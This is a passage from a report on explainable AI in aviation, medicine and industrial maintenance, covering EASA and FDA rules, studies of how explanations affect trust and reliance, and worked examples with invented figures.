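When the runway system detects an unfamiliar image or estimates high uncertainty, it disables its guidance. Suppose the guidance would be dangerously wrong on 10 of 500 approaches, and this monitor switches it off on 9 of those and 25 others. Pilots then see dangerous guidance on 1 of the remaining 466 approaches, or about 0.2% instead of 2%. But 25 of the 34 interruptions were unnecessary, and pilots who notice this may start to resent the monitor.

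The benefit depends on the uncertainty estimate being right, not on the pilot understanding the network. A company can check the estimate by counting how often the true position lies within the stated margin. It should count approaches rather than video frames, because 1,000 frames from ten approaches are closer to ten independent tests than to 1,000.

EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data. An airline needs it to check that its crews use the system safely. The company that obtained the approval needs it to detect drift and other departures from expected behaviour. Accident investigators need it to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and to find out whether communication between the crew and the system broke down. The aircraft has to carry memory that survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power, so that investigators can use it. Recording should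 start automatically, no later than the system itself.

In the runway example, EASA allows a system with little storage to record only its outputs, or only moments when it is uncertain or disagrees with other sensors. This is hard to reconcile with an investigator's needs, because a network that was wrong but highly confident at an airfield without a radio landing aid might leave no record of the images it received. Each input image is 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 0.8 megabytes. At ten images a second, a five-minute approach would need about 2.4 gigabytes uncompressed. Storing the images therefore seems feasible, although crash-protected memory costs more than ordinary memory.

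EXP-18 covers procedures, because a warning is useful only if the crew knows what to do next. The runway system has an easy fallback because its pilots can see the runway. A system for landing in fog would need a different fallback, and the company would have to show that crews have time to use it.

### Where the European rules stand

None of these objectives is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. They respond to the part of the EU AI Act that sets out duties on transparency and human oversight, which apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them.

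A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general standards to specific fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. It had not appeared by September. Meanwhile, companies can use the 2024 concept paper to prepare for approval, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby, says the proposal describes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert, while in delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human overseer. An automatic overseer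 can't use an explanation written for a pilot. It would depend on signals like those in EXP-05 to EXP-07, so monitoring would serve much of the purpose that explanations serve at lower levels.

The same summary describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which EASA could lower the level of assurance it requires of an AI system by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The rule would partly address the complaint that regulators count the accidents a new system might cause but not those it might prevent.

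EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules limit how critical an AI system may be and don't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Suppliers can retrain a model only offline and must introduce the new version through a documented process. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told the same publication that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and approvals for Level 3B in 2050.

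### The FAA, the joint standard and the pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which does. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible. The roadmap consists of principles and has no equivalent of EASA's numbered explainability objectives. A company seeking approval in both the US and Europe will find more detail in EASA's paper, but meeting EASA's objectives does not guarantee acceptance by the FAA.

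The two agencies do work on the same problems. The FAA published its own study of Daedalean's runway system in 2022, and EASA draws on that study throughout its worked example. In June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review work on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

Industry is meant to supply much of the practical detail. SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe run a joint working group on ARP6983/ED-324, a development standard for machine learning in aviation. Regulators usually accept the method in such a standard as one way for companies to meet their rules. In 2024, EASA described the standard as still in progress and planned to draw on it for ways to meet EASA's objectives. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still lists the group among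 EASA's partners.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and warns that AI may invent answers outside its operational domain without alerting the crew. It also insists that humans remain the only decision-makers, and objects to rules that might give AI even limited authority.

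A strict objection to black boxes would rule out the runway system, because nobody can follow the calculation inside its neural network. A pilot can still check the corners it finds, and an investigator can replay its inputs if the aircraft recorded them. If these checks count as tracking, the pilots and EASA nearly agree about explanation. Their dispute over authority is harder to settle, because every system from Level 2B upwards makes some decisions itself. EASA's example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot for flights with one human pilot, so the dispute concerns pilots' jobs as well as safety.

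Some developers are designing tools that leave decisions to pilots. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in a competition EASA held in September 2026. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker and the software makes its reasoning traceable.

### When a clinician can check the advice

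In US medicine, an explanation can determine whether software needs the regulator's approval at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
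- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

An AI tool that reads chest X-rays is a medical device, however well it explains its output. A tool that recommends a blood thinner may be exempt from device regulation if it shows the patient's risk factors beside the guideline that links them to the drug, because a doctor can then check each step.

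The fourth condition is harder to apply to a model that has learned patterns from thousands of records. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the logic of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. It also recommended that the software flag missing or unusual patient data. Most of this is documentation about the software as a whole, and a list of Shapley values would cover only a small part of it. A doctor who saw that kidney function contributed 0.12 to a risk score would have no way to check whether that contribution was justified.

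The FDA loosened the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA can't change them through guidance.

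The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and nobody has to show that clinicians actually review the advice. In aviation, EASA has a stricter rule for a similar case, the AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool must be qualified if people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without verifying them, but it may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. If a doctor could check a tool's recommendations but never did, the tool would still meet the American condition but not the European one.

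The FDA's transparency expectations for software that does count as a device are broad, and a developer can meet most of them without explaining individual outputs. The guiding principles for machine-learning devices that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 describe transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting known limitations and performance in relevant groups of patients.

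In the EU, most medical AI must satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's application where the law for a sector such as medical devices already has similar requirements for AI. Until the Commission does so, a manufacturer can't assume that meeting medical device law will be enough.

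### The "false hope" objection

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions to clinicians or patients. Their main example is a heatmap for a chest X-ray that a model has classified as pneumonia. The highlighted region may contain signs of infection, but it also contains the edge of the heart and blood vessels. The heatmap doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether the model relied on a texture produced by the X-ray machine. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for themselves.

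They recommend thorough validation instead, on the developer's own data and at other hospitals. They still consider explanations useful when developers and auditors examine them across many cases to find faults in a model or learn something new from it.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. Medical theories are often wrong, so London trusts careful tests of results more than plausible mechanisms.

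A study of a widely used medical model supports the call for validation. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported a chance of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers found 0.63 at their own hospital. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. An explanation of each alert could not have revealed the missed patients, because the model raised no alerts for them.

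One reply is that validation can miss a dangerous pattern if the pattern also holds in the test data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described models that were trained to predict deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Tests at other hospitals might well have confirmed the pattern, since doctors there would also have given asthma patients extra care. The researchers could see the problem in an interpretable model and remove it. This is a strong argument for explaining how a model behaves in general, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept, but it doesn't justify relying on a heatmap for a single patient.

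Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022) defend interpretability on legal and ethical grounds in *Machine learning in medicine*. They argue that the comparison with drugs fails when a model takes over decisions from clinicians, because negligence law is based on the assumption that a human can account for those decisions. They also think bias is easier to find in an interpretable model. The legal argument shows why hospitals want reasons for a model's decisions, but a false reason would not help a court establish what went wrong.

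Clinicians also have to decide about one patient at a time, and they can't tell from a validation study's average which outputs are wrong. An explanation helps only if it makes them doubt wrong outputs much more often than right ones. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients. With explanations, clinicians reject 30 of the 50 wrong outputs but also 10% of the right ones. If every rejected output leads to the opposite decision, they correct 30 errors and add 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. To break even, they could reject no more than about 3% of the right outputs.

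A well-tested confidence estimate may serve this purpose better than a heatmap, because developers can check directly whether errors are more common when confidence is low. EASA's objectives require such an estimate for individual outputs and a warning when an input is unlike the training data. A hospital buying an AI device can ask for both, as well as validation results from patients like its own.

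## User trust: how to measure it and what explanations do to it

A deployer can test with its own staff whether explanations make people doubt wrong outputs more often than right ones. Many organisations instead ask users whether they trust the system. Suppose a plant surveys its operators before and after the supplier of its alarm system adds explanations, and average trust rises from 4.5 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. The survey can't show whether the operators now make better decisions or accept more false alarms.

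### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour: how often people adopt the system's answer. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether that answer was right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that high trust is poor evidence of appropriate reliance. People may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they distrust. These are the common measures:

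| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Average rating of statements such as "I can depend on this system" | What users do |
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Whether the AI was right |
| Accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | Which mistakes users accepted or corrected |
| Over-reliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that users accept | Right answers they reject |
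| Under-reliance | Share of the AI's right answers that users reject | Wrong answers they accept |

Researchers calculate the last two in different ways. Some count only cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI, so rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

A trust survey can also miss a benefit of explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 223 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Marks on the image made the emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their diagnoses. The radiologists showed no clear gain in accuracy or confidence.

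### A user test that includes wrong answers

The plant can measure all this with three groups of operators: one that works without AI, one that sees only the AI's answers, and one that sees the answers with explanations. Comparing the first and third groups shows what the whole system adds, while comparing the second and third shows what the explanations add. A supplier that reports only the first comparison can credit its explanations with a gain that came from the AI's answers.

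Every group should judge the same past cases, with known outcomes, in random order. The cases must include some that the AI got wrong, both false alarms and missed failures. The plant should assign people to groups at random, because volunteers for the explanation group might be unusually keen on AI. If the plant has too few operators for separate groups, each operator can judge some cases with explanations and others without, with half the operators starting with explanations and half without.

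Suppose the test has 100 cases, and in each one the operator decides whether a pump needed repair within the week. The AI is right on 80 of them. The figures are invented:

| | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed, of 80 | – | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong AI answers followed, of 20 | – | 12 | 16 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 68 | 78 | 80 |
| Under-reliance | – | 12.5% | 5% |
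| Over-reliance | – | 60% | 80% |
| Stated trust, 1 to 7 | – | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Because these are yes-or-no decisions, an operator who rejects a wrong answer gets the case right. Without explanations, operators follow 70 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, so they get 78 cases right. With explanations, they follow 76 and reject 4, so they get 80 right.

The supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised both trust and accuracy, even though the operators now accept four-fifths of the AI's mistakes and are only as accurate as the AI working alone. They correct four of its errors but also overrule four of its right answers. This is a common outcome. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

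Accuracy can rise in this way because the AI is usually right. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right answers that people follow and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that they follow. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

In the example, explanations raise $a$ from 0.875 to 0.95 and $b$ from 0.60 to 0.80. This improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time. If the sensors drift and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, but $a$ and $b$ stay the same, overall accuracy is 68.5% without explanations and 65% with them.

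The difference $a-b$ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the AI's accuracy. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Here it falls from 27.5 to 15 percentage points, so the explanations made the operators easier to persuade and worse at spotting errors.

The cost of each mistake also matters. Suppose each of the six extra right answers saves a needless inspection, and each of the four extra wrong answers is a missed failure that costs as much as ten inspections. The explanations then save six inspections but lead to missed failures that cost as much as 40.

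### Recording the first answer

Over-reliance figures include mistakes that people would have made anyway. To separate these, researchers often ask for an answer before showing the AI's and then let the person change it. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. In the example it might give:

| AI's answer | Operator's first answer | Cases | Right in the end, answer only | Right in the end, with explanation |
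|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |

When the operator's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised the share of answers corrected from 58% (14 of 24) to 83% (20 of 24). Researchers call this share relative AI reliance. When the operator's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the share of answers kept, called relative self-reliance, from 67% to 33%. Operators gave up a right answer after the AI's advice in four cases without explanations and in eight with them. The over-reliance rate rose only from 60% to 80%, so it understates this doubling.

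*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment. Explanations that included similar examples led to more useful corrections than feature-based ones. But people who saw examples were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

The two-step procedure may underestimate over-reliance in a plant. Making people commit to an answer first itself reduces over-reliance, whereas in real work the alarm arrives before the operator has formed an opinion. A plant that will show the alarm first should also show it first in the test, and can use the group without AI to estimate how many mistakes operators would have made anyway.

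### How many people, and which ones

The number of cases on which the AI is wrong limits how precisely a test can measure over-reliance. Answers from one person also tend to resemble one another, because some people are more trusting than others. If $k$ people each judge $m$ wrong answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the answers are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

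independent ones. Suppose each group has ten operators and $\rho$ is 0.1. With 20 wrong answers each, their 200 judgements are worth about 69, and the difference between 60% and 80% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. With only five wrong answers each, the standard error is about 10.5 points, and a real rise of 20 points could easily look like chance.

Most published experiments have plenty of participants, but few who resemble plant operators. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople, mostly recruited online. About a third of the studies used a simulated AI, and most measured reliance in a single session. An operator who has seen three false alarms in a week may behave quite differently, so the plant should repeat the test after a few months of use.

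### The pooled evidence

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is weak by the scale in their paper, though they call it moderate in the abstract. Squaring it suggests that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't show that explainability causes trust, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand.

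Results from clinicians are just as mixed. In the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, explanations increased trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could either increase or decrease it in two, depending for example on how complex or coherent the explanation was. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one study, physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs sometimes skipped the explanations or looked for ones that confirmed what they already thought.

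The evidence on performance is more useful to a deployer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people chose the right answer. To compare different tasks, Haag divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's scores:

| Explanations compared with | Studies | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
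|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | All | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations | All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI without explanations | Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI without explanations | High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 is less than 1. Someone with AI and explanations would outscore someone without AI about 64% of the time, but would outscore someone with AI alone only about 53% of the time. In the soundest studies, the effect of explanations was too small to distinguish from zero.

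In an earlier analysis of only nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found almost the same average effect, 0.07. They estimated that the true effect of a new system might fall between −0.59 and 0.74. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one system, and a deployer still has to run its own test.

Haag's analysis measured only accuracy, and found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. They may still affect people differently, because a type of explanation that leads to both more useful corrections and more harmful ones can leave accuracy unchanged. Some of the comparison groups also saw the AI's confidence, which may have given them part of the benefit expected from explanations.

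### Heatmaps in a factory and in hospitals

Some experiments have found much larger benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps on people doing their usual kind of work. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score, and about half also saw a heatmap of where a defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

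The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good boards with the accuracy on defective ones, or the accuracy on X-rays with lesions with the accuracy on those without. This prevents someone from scoring well by approving everything.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
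| AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers with heatmaps followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones, without taking longer per image. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone. The radiologists were more like the hypothetical operators. Their accuracy rose because they followed more correct predictions, but they overruled fewer wrong ones.

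The evidence about errors is limited in both cases, because the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. With so few errors, the fall from 57.7% to 50.8% among the radiologists could be due to chance, and even the clear improvement in the factory might not hold if the AI had made five different mistakes.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with heatmaps raised it by 4.4.

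The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier experiment found a smaller benefit because its participants had also seen biased AI, which may have lowered their trust in the good explanations. That may be right, but it would make the factory result weaker evidence of how well explanations work in practice, because real users will see bad predictions too. Plant managers need to know how well explanations work after that happens.

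The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the AI. A worker can compare a highlighted corner of a circuit board with the picture of a faultless board and see that a component is missing. A clinician can't check a highlighted patch of lung this way because, as Ghassemi and colleagues pointed out, the heatmap doesn't show what in that patch mattered. If the model relied on the patient's age, no part of the lung would show it clearly.

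### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations help in some tasks and fail in others because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people tend to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

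In a simple version of this, suppose the AI is wrong with probability $q$, a wrong decision is worth $L$ seconds of effort to avoid, and a check that always finds the error takes $c$ seconds. Checking is worthwhile if

$$c<qL$$

If an AI is wrong one time in five and its operator would spend three minutes to avoid a wrong decision, a check is worth up to 36 seconds. Tracing an alarm through the sensor logs might take 60 seconds, so the operator accepts the alarm unchecked. An explanation that names the two readings and the sensor test result might cut the check to 10 seconds, which makes it worth doing. But if the AI improves to one error in 50 cases, a check is worth less than 4 seconds, and the operator may stop reading an explanation that was useful with the less accurate model.

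Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, as the account predicts. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money, and they valued explanations more when these were easy to read or came with a difficult maze.

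This helps explain many of the disappointing results. In one earlier experiment, for example, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph. The AI's explanation listed its estimates for the ingredients, but judging each ingredient was about as much work as judging the meal.

The account also fits the circuit boards, where the highlighted spot narrowed the search to a few square millimetres. But nobody measured the effort of checking in either of Senoner's experiments, and it is easy to assume after seeing the results that the explanation that helped was the one that was easy to check. A fairer test would be to time people on the checks first and then use those times to predict which explanations will help. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case because anyone can verify a route by following it. A pump operator can check some of the readings behind a prediction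 about next week, but can't verify the prediction itself.

An explanation that is easy to check helps users catch only the errors that the check can expose. If a false alarm comes from a loose sensor, a message that includes the sensor's self-test result gives the operator a reason to reject the alarm. If it comes from a shortcut in the model, the readings in the message may all be correct, so checking them may not reveal the error. An explanation can also draw attention away from errors elsewhere. For example, a radiologist who looks at the highlighted region may spend less time on the rest of the X-ray.

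Money affected the results of the maze experiments, so incentives matter in user tests too. Operators who know that nothing depends on their answers may check less than they would on shift. The plant could make the test more realistic by using familiar cases, giving operators as much time as they usually have and telling them their results afterwards.

### Explanations in the words of a language model

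Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which is easy to read but not necessarily easy to check. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such explanations help people catch mistakes.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to imagine working for a fact-checking service. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty and an explanation, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group's explanations gave reasons for the verdict, and another's gave reasons for the model's certainty or doubt. A third group's explanations only repeated the verdict and certainty in a sentence.

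| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and about equally well with or without an explanation. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

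Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with one. Opening fewer documents saves time if the explanation is sound, but it makes readers less likely to notice if the explanation misrepresents a document. However, some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its reasons.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may prevent the over-reliance that written explanations caused in earlier studies. Their experiment can't confirm this because every group had access to the evidence. It does show that people will use evidence that is one click away on the same screen. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links.

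Overall, participants who reported more trust in the AI used its verdicts more and the documents less, which would make high trust a possible warning sign. But the paper also reports that trust and use of the verdicts were negatively correlated within each of the three groups. This is hard to reconcile with the overall correlation, because the groups used the verdicts about equally often. The result needs to be repeated before a deployer acts on it.

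Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the combined answer, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Half of each group also read an explanation in ordinary language.

The explanations made people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was right. Because most of the advice was right, their decisions became more accurate, as with the radiologists.

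Showing the two separate conclusions made people follow the AI more when the conclusions agreed, but had no effect when they conflicted. The researchers had set up the study so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. At the pump plant, a message that vibration and temperature "both indicate failure" could be just as persuasive, even if alarms with two high readings are false as often as other alarms.

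### Ways to reduce over-reliance

If the user test shows that operators accept too many wrong answers, the plant can change how it presents the advice:

| Remedy | On the operator's screen | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The readings appear alone, and the AI's answer follows after the operator has chosen | Operators reject more right answers and take longer |
| Show confidence | "Failure risk 60%. At this level, 6 alarms in 10 have been real." | The figure is wrong for new conditions |
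| Evidence for and against | "For wear: vibration and temperature high. Against: oil clean, motor current normal." | More to read, and operators may pick the side they favour |
| Explain selectively | The explanation appears only when an operator seems about to dismiss a sound alarm | The system misjudges the operator |

Asking people to decide first has the best evidence of the four. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Another form makes them wait for the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in the main experiment on it also followed fewer of the AI's right answers. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey could lead a plant to drop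 the design that worked best.

In the invented test, operators who saw the AI's answers without explanations followed 70 right ones and 12 wrong ones. If writing down their own judgement first reduced these figures to 66 and 9, over-reliance would fall from 60% to 45%, but accuracy would also fall, from 78% to 77%. The plant should accept that loss of accuracy if the errors prevented are missed failures, but not if they are needless inspections. It could also use the procedure only for the highest-stakes decisions, since operators on a busy shift can't write down a judgement for every alarm.

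Stating how likely the AI is to be right is simpler than explaining its answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite evidence that a plain indicator of confidence may help people decide when to rely on AI, though Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the methods with no clear effect. In the fact-checking experiment, people did respond to certainty, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, so it couldn't help people decide which verdicts to use.

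The benefit therefore depends on whether the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right on 57 of the 60 cases in which it is confident and on 23 of the other 40. Operators could follow it on the 60 confident cases and use their own judgement on the rest. If they are right on 68% of the rest, as they were on the whole set without AI, the total is about 84 out of 100, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 68 for the operators alone. To beat the AI, they need to be right on more than about 58% of the uncertain cases. They may not manage this, because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

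**Evidence on both sides.** Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should stop recommending one answer and instead give evidence for and against each possibility. Users then have no single recommendation that they might accept without checking. The approach also suits diagnosis, where an operator may have to choose between a worn bearing, a loose sensor and a blocked inlet. The used-car experiment suggests that displaying a conflict is not enough. Mishra and colleagues recommend explaining the conflict and telling users what it means for the AI's reliability. For the pump, that could mean adding "When the oil is clean, half of these alarms are false", if the plant's records support it.

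A second opinion can also show people an opposing view, and Raees and Papangelis count second opinions among the methods that worked. However, Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. Two models trained on the same records may also make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make operators more confident in a wrong answer.

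**Selective explanations.** *Adjust for Trust* (2025) observes that written explanations tend to increase acceptance, which is harmful when users already accept too much but could be useful when they are too sceptical. It therefore proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, and predicts that this will prevent more wrong rejections than it causes wrong acceptances. A plant using this approach would need a reliable way to tell when an operator's trust has dropped, for example after several false alarms. It should also consider that those false alarms may give the operator good reason to be sceptical.

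These remedies change the same two rates, $a$ and $b$, so the plant can compare them in one test by adding a group for each remedy. Before the test, it should decide how much over-reliance is acceptable, based on the cost of a missed failure. The test should also include the group that sees only the AI's answer. If no version does better than the answer alone, the cheapest choice is to leave the explanation off the operator's screen and keep it for the engineers who investigate the alarm.

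## Turning explanations into operating decisions

An engineer investigating a pump alarm has to decide what to change, such as the bearing, the load or the lubrication schedule, and attributions don't determine that choice. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) argues that turning a SHAP chart into a decision to replace a tool takes expertise that a machining shop may not have.

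### From a ranking to a trial

The plant can average the absolute Shapley values for each feature over many pumps and rank the features. Engineers then set aside whatever they can't change and ask whether each remaining feature could cause failures. They try the best candidate on some of the pumps and count failures before changing the rest. For the pump model, the list might look like this (the figures are invented):

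| Feature | Average contribution, in points | Can the plant change it? | Could it cause failures? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 9 | Only by repairing something | Sometimes, but it is mostly a symptom | Look for the source |
| Warning light | 7 | Yes | No | Use it to choose pumps for inspection |
| Age of the pump | 5 | Only by buying a new one | Yes | Pass on to whoever plans replacements |
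| Days since lubrication | 4 | Yes | Yes, dry bearings wear faster | Lubricate 50 of 100 pumps twice as often |
| Season | 2 | No | Yes, through heat | Stock more bearings before summer |

The best candidate for a trial ranks only fourth. No one can control the season, but the plant can prepare for it.

Engineers should check what a model predicts before ranking its features. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a model for dairy machinery that classified all 258 test records correctly. According to the paper, it did so because the label "abnormal" was a threshold on a vibration measure that was also one of the model's inputs. A ranking of that model's features mainly reflects the label's definition and may reveal little about why machines fail.

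### The semiconductor study

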